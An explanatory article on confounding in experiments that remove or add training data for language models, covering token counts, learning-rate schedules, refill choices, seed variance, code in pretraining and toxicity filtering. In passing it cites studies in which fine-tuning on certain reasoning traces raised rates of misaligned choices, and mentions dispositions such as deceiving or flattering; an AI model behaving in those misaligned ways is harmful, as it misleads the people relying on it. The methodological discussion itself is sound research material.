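# Confounding when part of a language model's training data is removed or added

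## What else changes when training data is removed or added

Developers train a language model by running a large collection of documents, the training corpus, through it and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts each next piece of text well. The model's knowledge and habits come largely from that corpus, so a natural way to find the source of a habit is to train one model with some part of the data and another without it, and attribute any difference in behaviour to that part. The slice is the part that the experiment removes or adds. An arm is a training run in the comparison, or a set of runs under the same conditions.

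The method's weakness is that removing a slice of training data always changes something else. The model trains on either less text or other text in the slice's place, and both can change the model. Statisticians call this confounding because a second cause changes along with the suspected one, so either could explain the result. In data experiments, the second cause is usually something mundane, like the amount of text or the length of the documents, which makes it easy to overlook.

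### Tokens, stages and the learning rate

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, before the model processes it. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, counted 2,318 billion words and 3,059 billion tokens in an open English corpus, so a token is about three quarters of a word. At each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens, and an algorithm called the optimiser changes the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives a batch size of 4 million tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model.

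Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest, uses bulk text, mostly web pages. Midtraining continues on a smaller, better selected mix with more mathematics, code and question answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses example conversations to teach the model to answer requests instead of just continuing text. Many developers also add preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on scored attempts. SFT and the stages after it are called post-training. For one OLMo 2 model, *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining, 34 billion of midtraining and 1.6 billion of post-training. A slice of one billion tokens would be 0.02% of the pretraining data and 3% of the midtraining data.

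The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers vary it over a run. Some raise it to a peak over a short warm-up and then lower it, often along a cosine curve. Others use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting the decline as the model moves on to high-quality data. The same document can therefore affect the model differently depending on when it appears in training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems only in midtraining, the last tenth of their base model's training, captured most of the benefit of adding them throughout. Midtraining in their set-up also refreshes the learning rate, so this comparison can't separate the effect of adding the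 documents late from the effect of step size.

### The comparison as a causal experiment

Ordinary records of how models perform are a poor guide to causes. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a router that sends harder questions to a larger model, which makes its average score look worse than the smaller model's. A training experiment avoids this problem because the researcher sets the data. Frauen and colleagues use notation from statistics in which Y(a) is the outcome if the developer chooses option a, and the effect of choosing a over a′ is the average of Y(a) − Y(a′). *Rewriting History* (2025), a paper on changing pretraining data to study behaviour, uses the same idea when it defines the causal effect of a property of the data as the measurable change in behaviour after a controlled intervention on that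 property.

Soldaini and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens, varying one curation decision and holding the architecture and training fixed. They wrote that such a comparison can "isolate the impact of specific dataset curation decisions". The comparison does isolate the effect of a decision, but that decision can change the data in more than one way. One of their rules drops paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, and it flagged 22.7% of the characters in their web text. If a model scores better under the rule, a developer has a good reason to use it, but a scientist cannot tell whether the headings and menus did harm or the extra prose that replaced them did good.

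### What moves along with the slice

Removing data also shortens training, and adding data lengthens it. Deleting 8 billion tokens from a corpus of 100 billion, at 4 million tokens a batch, cuts the run from 25,000 steps to 23,000. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on narrow data alone with models that also received two parts of ordinary pretraining text for each part of narrow data. The second group trained for three times as many steps and so ended up further from the original model. The paper argues that this extra distance should, if anything, have exaggerated the trace of the narrow data in the mixed models, yet the effect was still only about half as large as in the others. The confound therefore probably works against the finding, which makes it much less worrying than one that favours it.

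Almost any criterion for choosing which data to remove or add also affects the mix of topics or writing styles. Frauen and colleagues note that filters for English may shift the distribution of topics, and that filters for toxic language may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect. Researchers can check whether such a difference explains a result by splitting the data on that feature and looking for the result in both parts. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which links misaligned behaviour to fine-tuning on certain reasoning traces, did this for sentence complexity, density of formal connectives and word count. In every subset, the misalignment rate was 24 to 29 percentage points higher than with control data. These three features are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the method can't rule out features that nobody measured.

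Document length is easy to overlook because researchers sometimes count documents and sometimes count tokens. In the pretraining mix of *Olmo 3*, academic PDFs are about 2% of the documents and 13.6% of the tokens. They average about 9,600 tokens each, compared with 1,400 for a web page. Deleting a million random documents from the mix would remove about 1.5 billion tokens, while deleting a million of the PDFs would remove 9.6 billion. Deleting the PDFs would also leave fewer of the long texts from which a model can learn to use distant context.

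Removing data can also increase repetition. Large corpora already repeat their scarcer kinds of text. The *Olmo 3* mix includes its LaTeX scientific papers about 2.4 times and its mathematical web pages about 4.5 times. If an experimenter removes some documents and keeps the total number of tokens constant without adding new text, the remaining documents must repeat more often. Tice and colleagues replaced the documents that their filter flagged by resampling the ones it kept, which gave 500 billion training tokens from 453.5 billion distinct ones. Frauen and colleagues mention the converse case, in which removing duplicates changes how often facts appear and shifts the balance between memorising and generalising.

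Removing data also changes when in the training schedule the model sees each remaining document. If 8% of the data is removed evenly, a document that used to appear after 60 billion tokens now appears after 55.2 billion. The experimenter can compress the learning-rate schedule to fit the shorter run, which keeps the learning rate roughly the same for most documents, or leave the schedule unchanged and stop early. Stopping a 100-billion-token cosine schedule at 92 billion tokens leaves the rate at 11.4% of its peak instead of the planned 10%, which is probably harmless. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule that declines linearly to zero over the last tenth of the run, the same early stop leaves the rate at 80% of its peak, and the model misses most of the decay stage, when it would have settled.

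The 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model finished pretraining slightly above its target learning rate, at 6.21 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 6 × 10⁻⁵, because its developers stopped a 5.93-trillion-token schedule at 5.5 trillion. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows a remedy. It compares checkpoints of one model after different amounts of pretraining, and lowers each checkpoint's learning rate to zero over 5 billion tokens before any fine-tuning. The remedy also matters for later stages, since *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) links how pretraining ends to how well fine-tuning works. If two arms finish at different learning rates, they could diverge after fine-tuning because of the rates rather than the slice.

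### Why the effect depends on the refill

Write p for the list of shares that the different kinds of text have in the corpus, so that the entries of p sum to 1. Let N be the total number of tokens and B(p, N) the average behaviour score of models trained on such a corpus. The slice is kind j, with share p_j. Removing it while keeping N fixed frees a share p_j of the training budget, and the experimenter has to give that share to something. Call the distribution of the replacement text r, again with entries that sum to 1 and with r_j = 0. In the new mixture p′ every other kind k has the share p_k + p_j r_k, and

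effect of slice j, given refill r = B(p, N) − B(p′, N).

There is one such effect for every choice of r. Until the experimenter names r, "the effect of the slice" has no definite value.

Statisticians have addressed this problem for mixtures such as alloys, cement and cake. Henry Scheffé's *Experiments with Mixtures* (1958) gave the standard equations for products whose quality depends on the proportions of their ingredients. Those proportions sum to one, so changing one forces offsetting changes in the others, as Minitab's *Cox's and Piepel's component directions through the design space* explains. In 1971, David Cox proposed starting from a reference mixture and, when one ingredient's share changes, keeping all the others in the same proportions to each other. This gives each ingredient's coefficient a definite meaning, which *A Note Comparing Component-Slope, Scheffé, and Cox Parameterizations*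 (Piepel, 2006) describes as the predicted difference between the pure ingredient and the reference mixture.

The simplest of Scheffé's equations makes the dependence on r visible. Suppose that the kinds of text contribute additively, so that B is the sum of β_k p_k for some numbers β_k. Real training is surely less tidy, but in this case the formula above reduces to

effect = p_j × (β_j − average of β over the refill).

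Suppose the score is a rate of bad behaviour, and the slice makes up 8% of the corpus and has a β of 50. With a refill whose average β is 30, the slice appears to raise bad behaviour by 1.6 percentage points. The same slice appears to have no effect with a refill at 50, and appears to lower bad behaviour by 1.6 points with a refill at 70.

Plain deletion, which means removing the slice and training on what is left, looks like a way out because it adds nothing. But the remaining kinds of text then take up the shares p_k / (1 − p_j), since they must again sum to 1. A random refill, drawn from the remaining corpus in its existing proportions, has r_k = p_k / (1 − p_j), and putting this into the expression for p′ gives

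p_k + p_j p_k / (1 − p_j) = p_k / (1 − p_j),

which is the same mixture. It is also Cox's convention, with the original corpus as the reference. Plain deletion and random refill thus differ only in the total, N(1 − p_j) against N, and in repetition if the refill consists of documents that the model has already seen. A random refill repairs the token count and leaves every distortion of topic, style and length as it was.

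In a mixture-amount experiment, the total amount varies as well as the proportions of the ingredients. One such study gave mice ten blends of three hormones, each at three total doses. Hasan and Ahmed (2024), in *Order of Addition in Mixture-Amount Experiments*, revisit that study and construct designs for experiments in which the response depends on the proportions, the total and the order in which the ingredients are added. Removing a slice of a training corpus also changes all three. Documents are more complicated ingredients than hormones, however, because each has a topic, a style and a length.

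### A worked example

Suppose a corpus of 100 billion (100B) tokens includes 10B tokens of science, and a filter removes 8B tokens that have some suspect property. If 6B of the removed tokens are science, the remaining 92B include only 4B of science, so the science share drops from 10% to 4.3%. If a model trained on the remaining data answers chemistry questions differently, the cause may be the removal of the suspect property or the loss of more than half of the science.

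A random refill brings the total back to 100B tokens but leaves the science share at 4.3%. To restore the share, the experimenter needs 6B tokens of science in the refill. If these come only from the 4B that survived, the model sees that text 2.5 times on average. The token count and topic mix then match the original, but the science text is more repetitive and less varied, with only 4B distinct tokens. New science text from another source would fix both problems, but it will tend to differ in style, length or date.

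| Arm | Total tokens | Science share | Distinct science tokens | Average passes over that science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 100B | 10% | 10B | 1 |
| Plain deletion | 92B | 4.3% | 4B | 1 |
| Random refill by resampling | 100B | 4.3% | 4B | 1.09 |
| Topic-matched refill by resampling | 100B | 10% | 4B | 2.5 |
| Topic-matched refill with new text | 100B | 10% | 10B | 1 |
| Random removal of 8B | 92B | 10% | 9.2B | 1 |

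Matching one property can disturb another, so the choice among these arms depends on which disturbance is least likely to be mistaken for the suspected effect. Token-matched replacement removes a slice and refills with other data so that the total stays the same. Topic-matched replacement is a version of this that refills only with documents on the same subject that lack the suspected factor. Where no such documents exist, researchers can write or generate a synthetic matched control, which resembles the slice in topic, format and length but omits the factor. Size-matched random removal, the last row of the table, instead deletes the same amount of data at random, so that both arms are equally short. An in-place edit changes words inside documents but keeps every document in its position in training, which avoids most of the bookkeeping.

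Experiments that add data can also either hold the total fixed, so that the new data replaces some of the old (a competitive design), or keep all the old data and let the total grow (an additive design). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes routine use of a competitive design in which each small trial run draws half its data from an established mixture and half from the new source. If a source does badly in such a trial, it may be harmful, or it may just be less useful than the text it replaced.

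Fine-tuning sets are small enough for much closer matching. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) trains models on a teacher model's choices between two ordinary words. Its control arms have the same prompts, vocabulary, number of rows, data order, optimiser and number of updates, and differ only in which word is paired with each prompt. The strictest control also keeps the total count of each chosen word, and reassigns words among prompts until half the prompts have a word the teacher did not choose. Experimenters rarely match data this closely when working with billions of tokens of natural web text.

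### Run-to-run variation

Even two training runs on identical data produce different models, because each run starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order. A number called the seed determines both. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the seed affects the resulting model by training five small models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each on the same corpus with the same settings. Including the originals, this gives ten seeds per size.

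Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree on everything. By the end of training it was about 0.5, so two runs could reach nearly the same score while getting different questions right. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters also had sudden spikes in training loss, and their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean. None of the 40 runs at smaller sizes had this problem. Ten runs make 45 possible pairs, and 16 of those pairs contain exactly one of the two bad runs. Someone who picked two of the ten at random and labelled one of them "without the slice" would therefore have had a 36% chance of finding a large effect even though no data had been removed.

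If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation σ√2, and the difference between averages of n runs per arm has standard deviation σ√(2/n). With σ at 2 percentage points, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gap of 3 points is weak evidence of a real effect. Ten runs per arm reduce that standard deviation to 0.9 points. With one run per arm, the experimenter cannot estimate σ from the experiment, but a very large gap can still be convincing if the experimenter has some idea from elsewhere of how much scores vary between seeds. Many experiments have single runs because pretraining takes so much compute. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter pretraining runs of Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips.

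Using the same seed in both arms may give them the same starting weights, but they soon read different batches if documents are deleted before the data is packed into sequences. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that their training software shuffles documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed produces new sequences as well as a new order. Deleting documents before packing has a similar effect because it shifts the boundaries of later sequences.

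The effect of a very small slice of data can be too small to distinguish from noise. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) continues pretraining from a saved checkpoint with some tokens changed. Changing 0.001% of the data generally had no measurable effect on behaviour, while changing 0.1% had a clear one. At 5%, the model's general prediction error began to rise slightly, so a large intervention can also affect more than its target.

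### Dispositions

A capability is what a model can do, such as solve an equation. A disposition is what it tends to do when it is able to respond in several ways, such as refusing or complying, flattering or correcting, deceiving or admitting. Dispositions are easier to change by accident than capabilities because the model often assigns similar probabilities to the competing responses. Suppose the log-odds between two responses shift by 0.2 in favor of the first. If the model chose the first response 50% of the time before the shift, it now does so 55% of the time. If it chose that response 99% of the time, as it might on an easy factual question, the rate rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

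A model's score can shift because of the form of the question. Tice and colleagues test their models on 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. They average every result over eight prompt formats (four wordings, each in both answer orders) because models are sensitive to wording and order. They also put a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into midtraining so that their models would know the format. Removing quizzes or forum threads from the training data takes away some of that familiarity, so the score for misaligned choices may change even if what the model learned about misalignment has not. *Olmo 3* gives a related reason for keeping question-and-answer and chat data out of early pretraining: such data has an outsized influence on test results and can confound experiments on other sources.

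The measurements can also be noisy or biased. Van der Wal and colleagues found large variation between seeds on tests of gender bias, and suspect that it reflects small or badly made tests more than real differences in bias. Models that grade free-form answers are known to sometimes prefer long ones, and adding or removing a slice of unusually long documents could well change how much the trained model writes. Grading more answers would not remove this bias. Frauen and colleagues observe that when a judge is biased towards length, a larger sample only makes the biased estimate more precise.

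## Adding source code to pretraining

Many developers believe that training on source code makes a language model better at reasoning, even about questions unrelated to programming. In 2022 Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot speculated that code partly explained the improvement between two series of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *To Code, or Not to Code?* that code rose from 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3. Reasoning is a capability, so experiments on code reveal little about whether a model will refuse, flatter or deceive. They are still useful for studying confounding, because researchers have added code in two ways that answer different questions.

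### Comparisons that changed more than the code

Much of the early evidence about the effect of code came from comparing released models. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) explain why this evidence is weak in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* Companies often disclose little about their training data. When an open model has both a plain and a code version, as with Llama 2 and Code Llama, the developers usually made the code version by training the plain one further on code, so it was also trained on more data in total.

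In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained their own model, CodePanGu, on text and Python code. They compared it with PanGu, an existing text-only model of the same size (2.6 billion parameters). CodePanGu scored higher on all four tests unrelated to programming: 36.1% against 32.2% on analogies, 28.7% against 27.0% on Chinese legal questions, 46.1% against 45.9% on science, and 40.9% against 36.4% on logic. The logic scores are consistent with a test of 22 questions, so that gain is probably one extra right answer. The tests also seem insensitive, because a text-only PanGu five times larger did no better than the smaller PanGu on law and slightly worse on science.

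Petty and colleagues put PanGu's training data at about 26.5 billion tokens and CodePanGu's at about 42 billion, nearly 60% more. They add that the two models differ in an architectural setting and in their optimiser settings. The tokenizers also differ, with vocabularies of 40,000 and 130,044 entries. This could matter because Ma and colleagues scored most tests by which answer the model assigned the highest probability, and the two models split the same answer into different tokens. Ma and colleagues seem to have matched PanGu's text and added code, so the comparison lacks a model trained on 42 billion tokens of text alone. Petty and colleagues raise a similar objection to Longpre and colleagues, who removed code without controlling the volume of data and found that question answering got worse.

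### The competitive and additive designs

Petty and colleagues trained models of 374 million parameters from scratch on mixtures of English web text and public code from GitHub. If m is the share of code, then

N_code = m × N_total and N_lang = (1 − m) × N_total.

In their competitive design, N_total is 132 billion tokens for every mixture and m runs from 0 to 0.9. The model with 90% code therefore sees only 13.2 billion tokens of text. In their additive design, every model sees the same 132 billion tokens of text, and the total grows with the code:

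N_total = N_lang / (1 − m).

They stopped this design at m = 0.5, where the total reaches 264 billion tokens. For each additive mixture, they also trained language-only models on the same total number of tokens. They ran each condition with five seeds.

Write B(L, C) for the average score of models trained on L tokens of language and C tokens of code, and let N be 132 billion. The arms give three differences:

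- code in place of text: B(N − C, C) − B(N, 0)
- code on top of text: B(N, C) − B(N, 0)
- more text on top of text: B(N + C, 0) − B(N, 0)

A developer who can train on only N tokens needs the first difference, which shows whether the model would improve if code replaced some of its text. This difference combines the benefit of the code with the harm from losing the text, but the developer has to accept both. A scientist who wants to know the effect of code itself would rather use the second difference, which keeps all the text and adds code. But the models with added code also train for longer, which might help whatever the extra data is. The third difference measures how much the same quantity of ordinary text would have helped.

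Subtracting the third difference from the second leaves B(N, C) − B(N + C, 0), which again measures the effect of replacing text with code, but at a larger budget. No comparison can change the amount of code while holding both the amount of text and the total fixed. The scientist therefore needs all three arms, and learns most when their results differ. For example, if adding code on top of text lowers a score that more text would have raised, neither lost text nor longer training can be the reason.

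### Where the two designs agree and where they part

Petty and colleagues fine-tuned their models on tasks that test whether a model can handle familiar words and structures in new combinations. One task is semantic parsing, in which the model translates an English sentence into logical notation. The easier questions use a known word in a new grammatical position, and the harder ones use a known structure in a new position. Another task is to turn active sentences into passive ones. The researchers also tested the models, without fine-tuning them, on the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks.

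For each task, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code in the training data. The table gives each slope as the predicted change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no code to all code. The additive models were trained on at most 50% code, so the predicted change over their actual range is half the figure shown. For the language-only arm, the slopes use the code share of the mixture with the same total amount of training data as each model.

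| Task | Competitive | Additive | Language-only, same totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic parsing, easier questions | +1.4 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| Semantic parsing, harder questions | +14.7 | +16.5 | −4.8 |
| Active to passive | −41.6 | −26.3 | −19.3 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +12.1 | +39.7 | not given |
| General knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 | not given |
| Shared meaning of word parts | −9.3 | −4.9 | not given |
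| Indirect answers (yes or no) | −1.3 | +0.6 | not given |

The semantic parsing rows are for COGS-vf, a version of the test with simplified notation. On its harder questions, code helps in both designs and extra text does not. At the largest total, the fitted accuracy is about 24% for the additive models and about 15% for the language-only models, which is good evidence that code itself helps with this task. The gain is unlikely to come merely from models learning to close their brackets, an explanation Petty and colleagues considered. In the competitive runs, the share of outputs with balanced brackets fell slightly as the share of code rose.

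On the easier questions, adding code produced a small gain, but adding the same amount of text produced almost exactly the same gain. Without the language-only arm, the first gain would have looked like an effect of code itself. These models already scored about 97%, so neither addition could raise the score much.

On the passive task all three lines slope down, so some of the decline in the additive models may come from longer pretraining of any kind. But at the largest total, the code models still score much lower than the language-only models, at about 64% compared with 82%. The R² values that the paper prints beside its slopes are closest to 1 where the slopes are closest to zero, which is the opposite of the usual pattern for R². They are probably the share of variation that each line leaves unexplained. If so, the lines fit loosely, and the share of code explains only about 3% of the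 variation in the additive passive scores and 28% in the competitive ones.

Arithmetic accuracy improves with more code in both designs, and the additive slope is about three times as steep. Part of that gap comes from the range of mixtures. In the competitive design, accuracy peaks at 40% to 50% code and then tends to decline as text becomes scarce, so the fitted line averages a rise and a fall. The additive design stops at 50% code, so its line covers only the rise. The additive models also trained for up to twice as long, and without language-only slopes the table can't show how much of the gain came from the longer training.

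General knowledge falls by a similar amount in both designs. Lost text can't fully explain the drop, because the additive models read all 132 billion tokens of text and still scored about 5 points lower when half their training data was code. The competitive design alone could not have shown this, since its models read less text as the share of code rose. Petty and colleagues suggest that a model may learn less about language when language makes up a smaller share of its data, even if the amount is the same. On indirect answers, the two slopes have opposite signs and are both close to zero, so code probably has no effect.

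To see whether code helps overall, the researchers compared the slopes with those they got after shuffling the code shares within each task. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, the real slopes were more spread out than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002) and had a higher upper quartile (p = 0.006), but their average was not significantly different. Code therefore seems to have made these models better at some tasks and worse at others, which is a much weaker result than a general improvement in reasoning.

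### Fixed totals and the order of the data

Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up from 0% to 100% of the tokens and text the rest. Relative to the text-only model, natural-language reasoning scores were 3.4% higher at 25% code, the best share, and 18.3% lower at 100%. World knowledge scores fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. A 3.4% relative gain on a score of 50 is only 1.7 points, and with one model at each share, it could be due to the random seed. The drops in world knowledge at 75% and 100% code are far too large to be explained that way.

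The paper's headline gains, 8.2% in reasoning and 4.2% in world knowledge, come from a different set-up. One model trained first on equal parts of code and text, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text, and was compared with a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone. Code appears to help world knowledge here, although it harmed it in the 200-billion-token series. Both results could be right, because the second set-up also changes the order of the data, with most of the text last. The headline gains therefore can't be attributed to the share of code alone.

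Another experiment varied the data in a final stage of 40 billion tokens, similar to midtraining. World knowledge rose 10.1% during this stage when 20% of the tokens were code, and 3.1% when none were. So even when the total number of tokens is fixed, the apparent effect of code on knowledge can change sign depending on the stage of training in which the model sees it.

### What counts as code

Code repositories contain comments and documentation, and sites for programmers contain a lot of explanation. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 20% of the programming code in a code-only corpus with Markdown, HTML and CSS, reasoning scores rose by 2.8% and programming scores fell by 15.7%. Replacing 15% with discussions, notebooks and question threads raised reasoning scores by 6.3%. Some of the benefit usually credited to code may therefore come from the prose that accompanies it.

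In the largest recent experiment, *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs, stripped of comments and explanations, from documents that mix code with language. They removed only the standalone programs and repeated the other categories in proportion to keep the total fixed. As expected, the model trained without standalone programs was much worse at programming. But it was better at mathematics, where the paper reports that including the programs lowered the average score by 14.38% in relative terms. The model without them also did slightly better on two tests of commonsense reasoning.

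This changes the earlier conclusion, since code without its surrounding prose doesn't seem to improve reasoning in general. The mathematical result is less certain. Zhao and colleagues trained four more models of other sizes and designs, and all four scored 3 to 7 points higher without code on the MATH500 test but higher with code on OlympiadBench, a harder test. For its main model, the paper reports a 47% relative loss from code on OlympiadBench.

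The data that replaced the code also included mathematics, so the model without code trained on more mathematics, which may be enough to explain its better scores. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe their results as the effects of substitution under a fixed budget. Testing whether code harms mathematical ability would require an arm that adds code while keeping all of the mathematics.

The paper proposes that models learn reasoning from documents with explicit intermediate steps. In its test, average mathematical performance rose by 17.56% when part of the mathematical data was replaced with more structured mathematical documents and the total amount of mathematics was kept fixed. The replacement documents matched the originals in topic but not in length. The paper gives the structured documents an average length of 2,821, against 531 for its ordinary mathematical corpus, so longer worked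 solutions could explain some of the gain.

Code also varies in complexity. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on programs of graded complexity often did better on reasoning than models fine-tuned on ordinary language, but the gains were uneven and were largest at intermediate complexity. A single slope for "code" averages over these differences.

### Choosing a mixture under a budget

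Developers mostly run competitive comparisons, which is reasonable for their purpose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how its developers chose a 150-billion-token midtraining mix for an 8-billion-parameter model. The candidates were a math-heavy mix, a balanced mix, a balanced mix with added code, and code alone. The developers chose the balanced mix with added code because it was the only one that improved on the pretrained model's results on every benchmark.

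The result of such a comparison may not hold for another mixture, though. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, kept 70% of a corpus fixed and varied the proportions of programming instructions and synthetic exercises in the other 30%. The score on a programming test was 19.5% with instructions alone, 22.6% when exercises made up a quarter of that 30%, and 15.9% when they made up all of it. A developer who tried only the two extremes would have concluded that the exercises were harmful.

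A training budget also usually limits computation rather than tokens. The computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer can train on more data within the same budget by making the model smaller. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80% at a fixed amount of computation. The best model size for code tasks increased with the share of code. An experiment that compares mixtures at one model size may therefore favour whichever mixture suits that size.

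*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) instead pools existing models and estimates that 15% to 25% code is best for natural-language tasks. This is close to Aryabumi and colleagues' figure, but most of the evidence comes from models that differ in many other ways, as in the early comparisons. Results from small controlled runs, on the other hand, may not hold for larger models. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. At 240 million parameters, mixtures that improved one benchmark often worsened others in the same category, while at 1 billion parameters related benchmarks tended to improve together. Petty and colleagues used models with 374 million parameters, closer to the smaller size, so some of the trade-offs they found may weaken in larger models.

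## Filtering toxic web text

Ordinary web pages include insults, slurs and threats, and developers often filter such text out of pretraining data so that their models will not imitate it. How often a model writes toxic text is mostly a disposition, since almost any language model can produce an insult, but recognising an insult is a capability. Filtering can change both. A filter also needs a mechanical rule for spotting toxicity, and any such rule removes some non-toxic text.

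### Filtering with the length of training fixed

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on variants of the Pile and of C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. They list the same training length for every model, 88,064 steps of 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 185 billion tokens. The filters therefore seem to have reduced the amount of distinct text but not the length of training. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 198 billion tokens in a version of C4 with no filter for offensive words. A model whose filter kept 61% of that would have been trained on the remaining text about one and a half times. Petty and colleagues object that removing code from these models' training data changed the volume of data, but the change was probably in the amount of distinct text.

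Longpre and colleagues scored every document with Perspective, a classifier that rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and removed documents above a chosen threshold. They measured toxic output by sampling 25 continuations of each prompt and recording how often at least one scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. Another test used prompts about gender, race and religion. They measured recognition of toxic text by fine-tuning each model to classify labelled examples. The table gives average changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

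| Filter | Data left | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Remove the least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
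| Remove low-quality text | 73.3% | +11.1% | +1.2% | +1.2% |

The strictest filter cut toxic output by half. The loss of text was probably not the main cause, because the quality filter in the last row removed about as much text as the 0.5 threshold and toxic output rose. The size of that rise is uncertain because the paper gives two slightly different sets of scores for the unfiltered model. With the other set, the rise would be about 6%. The quality filter also doesn't remove text at random, as a size-matched control would, because it keeps text that resembles Wikipedia and books.

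A more serious problem is that Perspective was used both to choose which documents to remove and to score the model's output. If Perspective rates some harmless way of writing as toxic, the filter removes that writing, the model produces less of it, and the score improves without the output becoming any less hostile.

The loss in recognition is smaller and less certain. The unfiltered model's scores on individual recognition tests differ by up to two points between the paper's two sets, so the drops at the milder thresholds mean little individually. But recognition got steadily worse as the filter got stricter, for both C4 and the Pile. Question answering also got worse, which Longpre and colleagues say may be because there was less data.

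The same paper has a good example of how removing one source shifts the rest of the mixture. Removing Wikipedia, 2% of the Pile, raised toxic output by 4.2%, although Wikipedia contains little abuse. Removing books, 7% of the Pile, lowered toxic output by 6.2%. But each variant had only one model, so the random seed could account for changes of this size.

### What a word list removes

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with and without its word filter, but trained no models on either version. The filter drops any document that contains a word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. It cuts C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The share of tokens is larger because the removed documents are longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the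 remaining ones.

Some of this difference arises because longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word. If each word has a small chance q of being on the list, a document of n words passes the filter with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1 in 10,000, a document of 400 words passes 96% of the time and one of 4,000 words passes 67% of the time, even though each word is equally likely to be on the list in both. A classifier can have a similar bias. Longpre and colleagues found that the documents Perspective rated as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. Books were the longest and most profane documents in the Pile, and they also scored well on quality. A toxicity filter may therefore remove a lot of fiction.

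Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of dialect, built from tweets, to measure how the word list affected different dialects. The filter removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. A word list doesn't account for who is speaking or to whom. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, which is less offensive when they use it. If speakers of one dialect use a listed word more often in friendly conversation, the filter removes more of it.

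African American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4 after filtering, which implies about 0.11% before. A change that small probably can't account for a large fall in average toxicity scores. It matters more for how well the model handles the dialect, but that effect would barely change an average over mostly standard English.

The filter changes the mix of topics for much the same reason. "Sex" is on the list but is also an ordinary word in medicine and law. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters and found that only 16, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, health, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to trigger removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a sample of removed documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive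 nor sexual. Later filters seem to have the same side effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports, tested the filtering strategies they found, and concluded that the strategies reduce harmful content but also further reduce the representation of vulnerable groups.

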